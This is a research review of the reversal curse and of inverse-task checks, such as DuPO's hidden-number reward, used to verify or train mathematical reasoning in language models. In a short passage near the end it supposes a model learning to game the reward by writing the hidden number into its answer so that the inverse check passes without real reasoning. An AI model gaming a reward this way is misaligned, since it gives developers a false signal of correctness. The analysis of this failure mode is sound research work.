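If this account is right, a training method that makes the model predict A from B should remove the curse, and several do. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested more precisely what such methods require by comparing ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masking, which hides parts of a sentence and trains the model to restore them. The first used models that read the words on both sides of a gap. The second gave an ordinary left-to-right model the sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence to predict.

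Ordinary training scored close to zero on reversed facts. The table gives the accuracy of the masking methods on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Reads both sides | Left-to-right with masking | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models learned to reverse a fact only if training sometimes hid A and made them predict it. Access to both sides of a sentence was not enough. On the two language datasets, the methods also used different models (BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and Gemma-3 4B), so the table does not show which method is better.

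Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the trained models' internal activity for "A is B" and "B is A", which should be similar if a model stores a fact once and reads it in either direction. The activity was not similar, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell a fact paired with its reverse from the same fact paired with certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. But the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

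There is also evidence that a model can learn some reverse facts without practising them. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which carry no information about who is married to whom. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when it trained only on the forward facts. The model did practise producing "Alice", but from Alice's own name and not from her husband's. Next-token training therefore does not make the reversal curse inevitable, although the model still missed about half the reversed questions.

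### Training text favours one order

Next-token training would cause little asymmetry in recall if texts stated every fact in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found, in experiments with controlled training data, that forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical once models had seen both orders. It also found that the models had learned that relations such as "parent of" and "child of" are inverses, so their errors had another cause.

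Real text tends to state a fact in one order more often than the other. Far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, for example, and they usually name him first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more data helps less than one might expect, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law. A few items are very common and most are rare, so even trillions of tokens contain many facts that appear only a few times and perhaps in only one order. The researchers therefore train on each text twice, once normally and once in reverse, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation.

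He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that diffusion language models also suffer from the reversal curse. This is surprising because these models fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right, so they should learn both directions. Uneven data may explain this too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists imbalances in the training data among the proposed explanations, along with the splitting of names into fragments that the model restores separately.

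### The reverse question may have several answers

A person has one birthplace, but thousands of people share it. Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty. If an output B fits K inputs and all of them are equally likely, the entropy of the input A given B is

H(A | B) = ln K

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. It is 0 with one possible input and about 1.61 nats with five. It is also the lowest average prediction error, or loss, that any model can reach. If the reward depends on reconstructing the input and there are five possible inputs (K = 5), even a model that does the inverse task perfectly recovers the original only one time in five.

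The excess loss, which is the loss minus the entropy, shows whether models have trouble with inverse tasks beyond this unavoidable uncertainty. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) measured it on 40,000 pairs (A, B) of random eight-character strings, which remove any influence of meaning or grammar. Each A was paired with one B, and each B with K different As. A small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on either A → B or B → A. The table gives the excess loss in nats, and its last column is for a simpler neural network that processes the whole string at once.

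| K | Different strings B | Excess loss, A → B | Excess loss, B → A | Gap | Gap in the simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes the gap to the way GPT-2 and similar models learn, but the experiment does not show that the model favours one direction as such. At K = 1, the only setting in which the two directions have equal entropy, there is no gap. Adding the entropy back to the B → A column gives total losses of 3.60, 3.68 and 3.65, so the difficulty of the inverse task hardly changed as K grew. The forward task became much easier, probably because the model had to learn to write only 8,000 or 5,000 different strings instead of 40,000. The experiment does show that a many-to-one task can be easier to learn than its inverse by more than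 the entropy accounts for.

The gap also nearly disappeared when GPT-2 started from its published pretrained weights. At K = 5, the excess loss was 1.41 on the forward task and 1.47 on the inverse task. At K = 8, the inverse task had the lower excess loss, 0.99 compared with 1.17 on the forward task.

A later experiment by the same researcher found the opposite asymmetry. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) removed the ambiguity from the inverse task by giving the model B along with a short code that identified which of the K possible As was correct. The model needed 1.7 to 4.4 times as many training steps to learn A → B as to learn the inverse. At K = 5, it needed 2,650 steps for A → B and 600 for the inverse. Sahasrabudhe suggests that the inverse task was easier because its examples came in groups that shared the same B, whereas the forward task required the model to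 memorise every pair separately. Each figure comes from a single run, and the forward task had longer outputs (six characters instead of four), so the exact ratios mean little. But the forward task took longer to learn at all four values of K.

The same experiment shows how a model that has not yet learned a task can look like one that lacks the information to do it. For hundreds or thousands of steps, the model spread its guesses evenly over the K possibilities, as if it had never received the code. Then it learned to use the code for all the groups at about the same time. A developer who tested the inverse task before that point might have concluded that the input could not be recovered.

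Evidence from ordinary text also counts against a built-in preference for one direction. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with the Llama2-7B design from scratch on normal text and on text with its tokens in reverse order. The losses in the two directions were almost identical throughout training, and more than half the texts were easier to predict backwards. A Llama2-7B already trained on normal text did worse on reversed text, as one would expect if the difference comes from training. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) made a similar comparison, and the forward models did better, according to Sahasrabudhe's summary. Neither study tests single facts. B comes before A in reversed text, so a model's success after training on it is compatible with the reversal curse and suggests that the order of the training text matters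 more than the model's design.

### Checking an answer with the reversed question

No published training method appears to use a reversed factual question as its reward. According to the survey in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), label-free methods mostly rely on majority votes, the model's confidence or the model's judgement of its own responses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which targets factual accuracy, compares responses with a checklist of verified facts and adds the score of a separate model trained to assess truthfulness. This report therefore uses the recall experiments to predict how a reversed question would affect training.

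Suppose a developer asks a model who Tom Cruise's mother is, then asks who that person's son is, and rewards the first answer if the model replies "Tom Cruise" to the second question. A correct first answer can fail this check because the model never stored the reverse fact, or stored it but cannot recall it. About two thirds of GPT-4's correct answers in 2023 would have failed, even with ten attempts at the reversed question. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of facts directly and 74% in reverse, which implies that between 11% and 31% of the facts it can recall directly would fail.

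The correct answers in a group all name the same woman, so they tend to fail together, and a wrong answer may then be the only one that passes. If a model invents the name "Mary Cruise", it could easily guess from the surname that her son is Tom Cruise, and training would favour the invented name over the real one.

The check would also work worst on rare facts, where a developer most needs it. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Training text is also least likely to state rare facts in both orders.

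Letting the model think before it answers the reversed question should reduce the false negatives, but it takes more computation. Multiple-choice questions should reduce them too, but they make it easier for wrong answers to pass. With four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose the model wrongly says that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, another Manchester club. If Oasis is the only Manchester band among the options in the reversed question, the model will probably choose it anyway. Training the model on both orders of each fact would address the cause, but a developer who has text stating those facts could check the model's output against it directly.

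## Solving a problem and recovering a missing number

The prompt for an inverse task in mathematics can contain all the information the model needs, unlike a reversed question about Tom Cruise's mother. In the usual inverse task, the model receives a word problem with one number hidden, along with the answer, and must find the hidden number. DuPO turns this task into a training reward, but researchers had already been using it since 2022 to test models and choose among their answers.

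*Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza et al., 2023) uses a problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The forward task asks for the total, which is 48 + 24 = 72. The inverse task replaces the 48 with a blank and supplies the 72. Because 72 is the sum of the missing number and half of it, the model can't find the number by undoing the steps one at a time. It has to write x + x/2 = 72 and solve for x = 48, which is still easy arithmetic but requires reasoning about a quantity it doesn't know yet.

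### The gap in 2023

Deb and colleagues converted three sets of word problems. GSM8K contains grade-school problems with several steps, and SVAMP and MultiArith contain simpler ones. A program hid the second number in each problem, counting words such as "half" as numbers. Each prompt included eight worked examples with written-out reasoning, adapted to the direction of the task. The table gives each model's accuracy on the hardest and easiest sets.

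| Model | GSM8K, forward | GSM8K, inverse | MultiArith, forward | MultiArith, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% | 97.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.4% | 10.8% | 97.0% | 14.5% |
| PaLM-2 | 60.5% | 15.2% | 95.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 37.0% | 6.8% | 89.2% | 11.0% |

A reconstruction reward based on these inverse tasks would have rejected most of the models' correct answers. Even if GPT-3.5-turbo had recovered the missing number only in GSM8K problems that it could also solve, more than four fifths of its correct answers would have failed a single round trip. For GPT-4, the figure is at least 58%.

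The odd results are on MultiArith, where three of the models solved about nine in ten problems or more but recovered the missing number in fewer than one in six. The inverse of an easy sum is usually another easy sum, so the models probably did not lack the necessary mathematics.

### How much of the gap was inability

The basic prompt kept the original question, "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether?", and gave the answer after it, but the model had to find the missing number. Deb and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo restate each problem before solving it, with x in place of the blank and the answer stated as a fact. In this example, Natalia sold x clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72, and the task was to find x. The researchers also tried rewording the problem without x, as a question about how many clips she sold in April.

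Letting the model write a Python program didn't help at first (9.3% on GSM8K). An ordinary program computes unknown quantities from known ones, so the model has to invert the problem before it can write the code. Adding SymPy, a library that solves equations, removes that step. The model can write x + x/2 = 72, following the order of the story, and SymPy solves for x.

| Method, all with GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K, inverse | MultiArith, inverse |
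|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Reworded without x | 19.7% | 40.5% |
| Reworded with x | 36.1% | 71.7% |
| Reworded with x, program and solver | 48.7% | 84.5% |
| Majority vote over nine answers from three methods | 58.3% | 92.0% |
| The same nine answers, checked by forward solving | 65.3% | 92.6% |

The last figure for GSM8K is higher than the model's forward score of 58.4%, but the comparison is unfair because the forward score comes from one attempt without tools. The fairest comparison is between 58.4% and the 36.1% for the problem reworded with x, since both scores come from one attempt with written-out reasoning. It gives a gap of 22 points instead of 48. Rewording alone removed about half the gap on GSM8K and more than two thirds of it on MultiArith.

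Some of the remaining failures could be due to missing information, if the answer did not determine the hidden number. Deb and colleagues examined 50 GSM8K problems that their strongest method got wrong and found no such case. In 10 of the 50, the model could have filled the blank without using the answer. In one of these, three quarters of a set of identical octuplets wore purple, the rest wore blue, and the blank was the share in blue. A sample of 50 can't rule out a few unanswerable problems, but most of the remaining failures on GSM8K look like weak competence.

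One of the SVAMP examples that Deb and colleagues print has no unique answer. A bus has 28 children on it, some get on and some get off at a stop, and 30 are left. The model is given the original answer, that 2 more children got on than got off, and has to find how many got on. The original number was 82, but any number from 2 upwards fits. Deb and colleagues checked only GSM8K for such cases, so it is unclear how much of GPT-3.5-turbo's drop on SVAMP, from 79.1% to 20.4%, is due to the model and how much to impossible questions.

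When a whole phrase is hidden instead of a number, the model can fill the gap by stating the answer. Deb and colleagues tested this kind of gap on 100 GSM8K problems, accepting any phrase that led to the right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded on 22 with the basic prompt, but 14 of its phrases merely stated the answer. In a problem about a football team that played 22 games, where the answer was 15 wins, the model wrote "They won 15 games". A reward that accepted such phrases would also accept them when the answer was wrong.

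### Solving forwards to check a hidden number

The last row of the table depends on checking a proposed value for the blank by putting it into the problem and solving the problem normally, which is the easier direction. If the model proposes 36 clips for April, the total is 36 + 18 = 54, not 72, so 36 is wrong. The check needs no further labels because the correct total is known in this task.

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 75.9% of correct numbers in this way and rejected 92.6% of wrong ones. The wrong numbers were between 2 and 10 times the correct ones, so they were probably easier to catch than the model's own mistakes. Deb and colleagues combine the verdict with the votes by Bayes' rule. If a candidate has a share p of the votes, the probability that it is correct is

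p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where a is the probability of the verdict for a correct number and b its probability for a wrong one. With the rates above, a candidate that has 2 of 9 votes and passes the check has a probability of about 75%. One that has 5 of 9 votes and fails has a probability of about 25%, so the less popular number wins. On GSM8K, the check added 7 points to majority voting.

A reconstruction reward does the reverse and grades the stronger direction with the weaker one.

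### Choosing among candidate answers

Researchers used the hidden-number task to choose among several answers to the same problem before anyone trained on it. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) have the model sample several answers and rewrite each one as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam". For each answer, they add the statement to the problem, hide the problem's numbers one at a time, and count how often the model recovers them. They then select the answer with the most recoveries.

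They hide each number because some don't affect the answer. In their example, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question asks for her weekend earnings. The answer, $169, would be the same however many hours she worked on Friday, so no model could recover the 9 from it. If a developer hid only that number, both correct and wrong answers would fail.

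Self-Verification raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, but only from 13.84% to 13.92% for the weaker code-davinci-001. Majority voting raised the weaker model's accuracy to 23.4%, which suggests that its samples often contained a correct answer that the backward check failed to pick out. Majority voting also beat Self-Verification on the stronger model, reaching 78.0%, and combining the two added only 0.3 points.

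FOBAR, short for "forward-backward reasoning", keeps the votes. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, leave the problem as it is, with x for the hidden number, and add a fixed sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x. They score each candidate c by

P(c) ∝ P_F(c)^α · P_B(c)^(1−α)

P_F is the candidate's share of the forward votes. P_B is its share of all successful recoveries, counted over eight attempts to recover each number in the problem. A constant of 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives both shares equal weight.

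In their example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the problem asks for the smallest. The model answered 21 in 16 of 40 attempts and 23 in the other 24, so voting would choose the wrong answer, 23. With the 69 hidden and 21 given as the answer, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts. Given 23, it always got 75, the sum of 23, 25 and 27. The combined score for 21 is √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, while the score for 23 is almost zero.

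At equal weights, FOBAR picks the candidate with the largest product of votes and recoveries, which limits the damage when the model is weak at the inverse task. Suppose a correct answer has 30 of 40 votes and a wrong one has 10, and the model recovers the hidden numbers in 2 of 24 attempts from the correct answer and in 3 of 24 from the wrong one. Recoveries alone would favour the wrong answer, but FOBAR keeps the correct one because 30 × 2 is greater than 10 × 3. The wrong answer would need more than three times as many recoveries as the correct one to win. If every attempt fails for every candidate, all get the same P_B and the candidate with the most votes wins.

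The protection fails when only one candidate has any recoveries. If the wrong answer gets one recovery by luck and the correct answer gets none, the wrong answer wins however few votes it has, because P_B measures each candidate's share of the recoveries, not how rare they were. At a recovery rate of 0.11, a correct answer has about a 6% chance of getting no recoveries in 24 attempts.

The next table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems. Every method except the single answer chooses from sampled forward answers.

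| Model | Single answer | Votes only | Recoveries only | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 76.6% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.7% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Recoveries alone slightly outperformed votes here, but the order depends on the prompt. When the examples in the prompt had longer solutions, text-davinci-003 scored 83.2% with votes, 81.3% with recoveries and 85.0% with both. The gain from using both instead of votes alone shrinks as the model improves. It does not require a particular formula, since an ordinary average of the two shares worked about as well.

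Jiang and colleagues also tested Self-Verification. With text-davinci-003 it averaged 75.8%, worse than taking a single answer and 6 points below their own method when that used only recoveries. Both methods use the same inverse task, but Self-Verification asks the model to rewrite each answer as a statement, which introduces errors, and in this test it chose only between the two most popular answers. The rewriting probably explains much of the difference, which would fit Deb and colleagues' findings about wording.

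Even a good backward check corrects only some mistakes. In the runs with longer examples, majority voting over GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers got 505 problems wrong. For 211 of those, no sampled answer was correct. FOBAR reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

Jiang and colleagues also report that models recovered hidden numbers about twice as often from correct candidates as from wrong ones. That ratio is useful for choosing answers but poor for a reward, because if wrong answers pass half as often as correct ones, the difference s − f that drives training is only half of s. In the triangle problem, by contrast, no wrong answer passed. Wrong answers may have passed more often in Jiang and colleagues' tests partly because the rest of the text gives away some blanks, like the octuplets' quarter, so the model can fill them whatever the proposed answer is.

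### Models of 2025 and 2026

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests nine aspects of mathematical ability, including recovering a hidden number. GPT-4 wrote the questions and, under a separate prompt, judged whether they were solvable. Human annotators agreed with 95.0% of its approvals.

| Model | GSM8K, forward | GSM8K, inverse | MATH, forward | MATH, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.4% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 72.7% |
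| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8% | 66.8% | 48.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 92.2% | 78.6% | 61.5% | 69.6% |

GPT-4's inverse score on GSM8K is more than twice the 38.6% from 2023. OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, but the questions also name the unknown and ask for it directly, much like the rewording that helped GPT-3.5-turbo. On MATH, two of the three models did better on the inverse task. This may be because Liu and colleagues left out any problem for which ten attempts produced no suitable question.

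They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. It solved 96.7% of GSM8K and 98.2% of MATH. For the inverse task, they report only how often it both recovered the hidden number and correctly explained a step of the solution, which was 85.6% on GSM8K and 75.3% on MATH. Its score for hidden numbers alone is probably somewhat higher, and some of the test questions are faulty, so the real gap on GSM8K could be small. The larger gap on MATH is harder to explain this way.

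*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison and covers 20 open models. It hides a randomly chosen number from each problem, has Gemini-3-Flash rewrite the problem to ask for that number, and keeps the result only if Gemini can solve it. This removes questions with missing information, though it may also remove hard ones. Each model answers every question ten times. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the "R1" models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

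| Model | GSM8K, original / reversed | MATH-500, original / reversed | AIME 2024, original / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 82.9 / 85.2 | 64.7 / 68.5 | 30.0 / 23.9 |
| R1-32B | 96.6 / 96.5 | 69.0 / 74.2 | 56.8 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5 / 91.2 | 68.7 / 73.4 | 36.4 / 31.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 93.2 / 89.0 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 32.5 / 21.1 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5 / 81.8 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 8.2 / 4.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52.1 / 41.4 | 29.7 / 31.6 | 1.4 / 1.1 |

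On grade-school problems, most of the reasoning models now recover a missing number nearly as well as they solve the original problem. R1-32B fails so few reversed GSM8K problems that at least 96% of its correct answers should pass a round trip. Older and weaker models still score up to about 15 points lower on GSM8K when the problems are reversed. On AIME 2024, R1-32B solves 56.8% of the problems and recovers the missing number in 37.5%, so at least a third of its correct answers would fail the round trip. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, but all nine reasoning models from the R1, Qwen3 and Nemotron families did worse on the reversed version of AIME 2024.

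Average scores also don't show whether a model solves the same problems in both directions. On MATH-500, Zhao and colleagues found that several models failed some reversed problems whose originals they had solved, but made up for it by solving others whose originals they had failed. Only the first group would cause false negatives in a reward. The model returned the original answer instead of the hidden number in 1.4% of responses to the rewritten GSM8K problems and in 5.7% when the original question remained in the text, which also suggests that wording causes part of the gap.

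Some models were far better at recovering the missing number than at solving the problem. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.6% on solving and 36.8% on recovery, and Gemma3-27B scored 16.4% and 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues point to the low solving scores and the small number of problems, but guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while the numbers in the problem are often small and sometimes predictable from the text. If a model can guess the missing number without using the answer, a reward based on recovering it would also go to wrong answers.

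The forward scores are also suspiciously low. Zhao and colleagues report 62.2% for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, whereas *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.6% for the smaller Qwen3-14B. One explanation may be that Zhao and colleagues set a tighter limit on response length. If reversed problems need longer reasoning, such a limit could also cause part of the drop on AIME.

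Training on inverse problems may narrow the remaining gap. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu and colleagues trained four models on a mixture of ordinary and backward problems. On 300 backward problems, a third of which exchanged a known quantity for the unknown one, a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model improved from 75.3% to 82.3% and Qwen3-14B from 90.3% to 93.0%. They also improved on ordinary GSM8K problems, by 4.7 and 0.8 points respectively. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train four older models on 1,000 GSM8K problems and their reversed versions, and compared them with models trained twice on the original problems. Including the reversed problems gave better results in 17 of 24 comparisons, but all the tests used forward problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became better at the inverse task.

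## DuPO: recovering one missing part of the problem

DuPO cites none of the earlier studies of hidden numbers. It goes beyond them by adding a training reward, a general definition meant to cover other tasks, and an automatic way of choosing which number to hide.

### The method on A + B

DuPO splits an input x into a known part, x_k, and an unknown part, x_u. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the whole input and writes an output y.
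2. The same model reads y and x_k, without x_u, and tries to work out x_u.
3. A program compares the result with the real x_u from the original input.
4. GRPO updates the model, using the result of the comparison as the reward for y.

The reward has the same form as the one for a full round trip, except that the distance now concerns only x_u:

r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ · d(x_u, T_cd(y, x_k)))

T_cd is the new inverse task (the letters stand for "complementary dual"). In mathematics, d is again a yes-or-no distance.

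The DuPO paper illustrates the method with the sum A + B. The inverse task treats A as known and B as unknown. Suppose A is 3 and B is 5. If the model answers 8, the inverse task computes 8 − 3 = 5, which matches B. If the model answers 9, the inverse task gives 6, so the answer fails. This check doesn't require the correct sum, because the original problem contains B.

The example shows how DuPO deals with missing information. Countless problems have the answer 8, but if the model is also given "3 + ?", the missing number can only be 5. The example is less good at showing how DuPO helps a model that is weak at the inverse task, because subtraction is about as easy as addition. Multiplying 53 by 61 shows this better. To recover both primes from the product, 3,233, a model has to factorise it, but if it is also given 53, it only has to divide to recover 61. According to She and colleagues,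 the inverse task should become easier in general for two reasons: the known part narrows down the possibilities, and the developer can choose an x_u that the model can recover.

Keeping most of the problem in view raises s (the share of correct outputs that pass), but it can also raise f (the share of wrong outputs that pass). She and colleagues call the two tasks a "generalized dual pair" if the inverse task recovers x_u, to within a tolerance, from the forward task's output for every input. This condition limits how often correct outputs fail, but not how often wrong ones pass. An inverse task that ignored the output y and correctly guessed x_u from the rest of the text would satisfy it and would reward every output equally. Such guessing becomes easier as the model sees more of the problem.

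### Writing and filtering the inverse questions

A program writes the inverse questions by searching each problem for numbers. It skips those that would make poor blanks, such as subscripts, the limits in inequalities like x ≤ 5, common bases of powers like the 2 in 2ⁿ, and the 3 in f(3). It replaces one of the remaining numbers with a randomly named variable, then adds a sentence that states the proposed answer and asks for the variable. In the examples that She and colleagues print, the original question stays in the text. Earlier tests by Deb and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues suggest that this wording itself causes errors, so rewriting the question might prevent some false negatives.

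She and colleagues collected 1,815,942 prompts from public mathematics datasets. Removing duplicates left 318,649 distinct problems, from which the program produced 1,059,671 inverse questions, or about 3.3 per problem. To find the usable ones, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 32 answers to each problem and then attempt the inverse questions from those answers. They kept an inverse question only if it passed two filters:

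- **Answerability:** at least one of the sampled answers leads the model to the hidden number.
- **Uniqueness:** at most one of them does.

They then repeated the process with Qwen3-4B and 8 answers per problem. They do not report how many questions survived.

Neither filter uses the correct answer, so the method still needs no labels, but it does need capable models. In one experiment, She and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions that its more fully trained version had helped to select. The base model therefore got some help from a stronger model, a kind of help they criticise in other methods. Filtering also takes a lot of computation. The first round alone required about 10.2 million answers, before any inverse attempts. She and colleagues listed this computation among the method's limitations in their preprint, but the conference version leaves it out.

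The table shows what the filters should do with different kinds of inverse question.

| Inverse question | Answers that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer determines the number and the model can find it | The correct one | Kept |
| The answer does not determine the number | None, except by luck | Dropped |
| The answer determines the number but the model cannot find it | None | Dropped |
| The rest of the text gives the number away | All | Dropped, if the sampled answers differ |
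| The model misreads the problem in both directions | One wrong answer | Kept |

Earlier examples fit several of these rows. Dana's hours on Friday don't affect her weekend earnings, so the answerability filter should remove a question that hides them. The uniqueness filter should remove the question about the octuplets, where the model could work out the missing quarter without the answer. But this filter can remove the question only if the sampled answers differ. If all 32 are the same, at most one distinct answer can pass, so the filter keeps the question.

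### A wrong answer can be the one that passes

The filters ensure that exactly one sampled answer passes, but that answer can be wrong. Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. Suppose the model misreads "half as many" as "twice as many" and answers 48 + 96 = 144. If it makes the same mistake in the inverse task, it solves x + 2x = 144 and gets the original 48, so the wrong answer passes. From the correct answer, 72, the same misreading gives 24 instead of 48, so the correct answer fails and the model is rewarded for the wrong one.

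Filtering with a second model does not solve this. If Qwen3-4B reads the problem correctly, 72 is the only answer that passes, so the question passes that filter too. The error comes from the model that answers the question during training, not from the question itself, and using one model for both directions makes matching errors more likely. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe a similar danger in methods that let a model reward itself. A reward based on only one view of a problem can create a "self-consistent illusion", and training often collapses as a result, though *DuPO* reports no collapse.

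Lucky passes are less harmful because the model attempts the inverse question again during training. Suppose a problem is too hard for the filtering model, which gives 20 different wrong answers, each with a 2% chance of passing. There is about a 27% chance that exactly one passes, in which case the question survives that round. But wrong answers to it still pass only about 2% of the time in training, so most groups have no passes and the model learns nothing from them.

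A model might also learn to put the hidden number in its answer. If it writes "48 + 96" instead of 144, it can copy the 48 in the inverse task without solving anything. DuPO's inverse prompt contains only the final answer, so the model cannot leak the number through its reasoning, but She and colleagues do not say whether they simplify that answer first. They report no case of this behaviour and no check for it.

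The filters also do not ensure that the model recovers the number reliably. Suppose a correct answer has a recovery rate of 0.11 and makes up 16 of the 32 samples. If the filtering model makes a separate attempt for each sample, at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds about 85% of the time, but if it makes one attempt per distinct answer, the chance is 11%. The DuPO paper does not specify which method was used.

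The filters drop an inverse question when the model never recovers the number. This protects the reward from the model's weakness at the inverse task, but it does not make the model better at working backwards, and it may remove the problems the model would learn most from. The filters probably remove more competition problems than easy ones, given how much worse reasoning models did on the reversed AIME 2024 problems in *ReverseMath*. Having several inverse questions per problem reduces the number of problems removed, since a problem stays in the training set as long as one of its questions passes the filters.

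### Results on four contests

She et al. trained four open models that were already good at reasoning and tested them on the American mathematics competitions AMC23, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT. The averages in the table weight each contest equally. The last two columns convert the scores into problems solved, out of 40 for AMC23 and 30 for each of the others.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Solved before, of 130 | Solved after |
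|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 30.2% | 36.5% | 43 | 51 |
| R1-7B | 49.6% | 55.0% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9% | 74.4% | 91 | 99 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1% | 84.4% | 102 | 111 |

She and colleagues say they sampled 32 answers to each problem and averaged the results, which would normally give a fractional number of solved problems. Yet all 32 scores for these models, before and after training, correspond to whole numbers. The scores for larger models in the same table do not; DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024, for example, is 23.94 problems out of 30. The scores for the trained models and their baselines may therefore come from one answer to each problem, either a single sample or the result of a vote.

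If the scores come from one answer per problem, chance could account for a good part of any one gain. Suppose Qwen3-4B solves 40 of the 130 problems half the time, and always or never solves the rest. The standard deviation would then be about 3 problems for its total on one run and about 4.5 for the difference between two runs, so a gain of 8 problems would be only suggestive evidence of improvement.

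The evidence is stronger when the four models are considered together. Of their 16 contest scores, 15 went up and one stayed the same, which would be very unlikely if training had no effect. DuPO probably did improve these models, but it is uncertain by how much. The DuPO paper also does not say how the saved version of each model was chosen for testing. Choosing the version that did best on the contests would exaggerate every gain.

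The reported results also contain smaller inconsistencies. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 after training is 70.0% in the main table and 73.3% in the ablation figure, a difference of one problem. In the preprint, the R1-1.5B model's average on three contests after training is given as 39.7%, but its three scores average 43.1%. These inconsistencies don't overturn the results, but they matter more than usual because the gains are only seven to nine problems.

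DuPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 2.5% to 20.0% on AMC23 and from 13.6% to 44.2% on MATH-500. These gains are better evidence than the Qwen results that the reward carries information about correctness, because random rewards have improved some Qwen models but have done little for Llama. Some of the gain may still come from learning to state a final answer in a readable form, since the inverse task needs one. A comparison with a reward for any readable answer would show how much.

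She and colleagues also report that DuPO's average of 32.1% for Llama beat the 19.0% of SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on labelled answers. If everything else is equal, a reward that estimates correctness should not do better than one computed from labelled answers. They say they used the same data and settings for all models, but a 13-point difference in this direction suggests that something besides the reward differed.

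### An inverse task that starts out easier

She et al. also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet learned to write out long solutions. Training raised its accuracy on the training problems from 15.2% to 56.5%, and its score on AMC23 from 20% to 70%. Before training, it already answered 52.6% of the inverse questions correctly, so the redesigned inverse task was much easier for it than the forward task, the opposite of the gap that DuPO was meant to overcome. This is partly because the filters had removed inverse questions that the filtering models could not answer.

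What the 52.6% implies for the reward depends on which answers the model was working from, and She and colleagues do not say. If it was working from correct answers, s was about 0.53 and nearly half of the correct outputs failed at the start of training. If it was working from its own answers, only 15.2% of them were correct, so many wrong answers must have passed. Even if every correct answer passed, the share of wrong answers that did would be

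f = (0.526 − 0.152) / (1 − 0.152) ≈ 0.44

The more natural reading is that this accuracy was measured on correct answers, because the uniqueness filter should have removed questions that so many wrong answers pass. But She and colleagues recorded it during training, when the inverse task works from the model's own answers. The first reading implies many false negatives, and the second implies many false positives.

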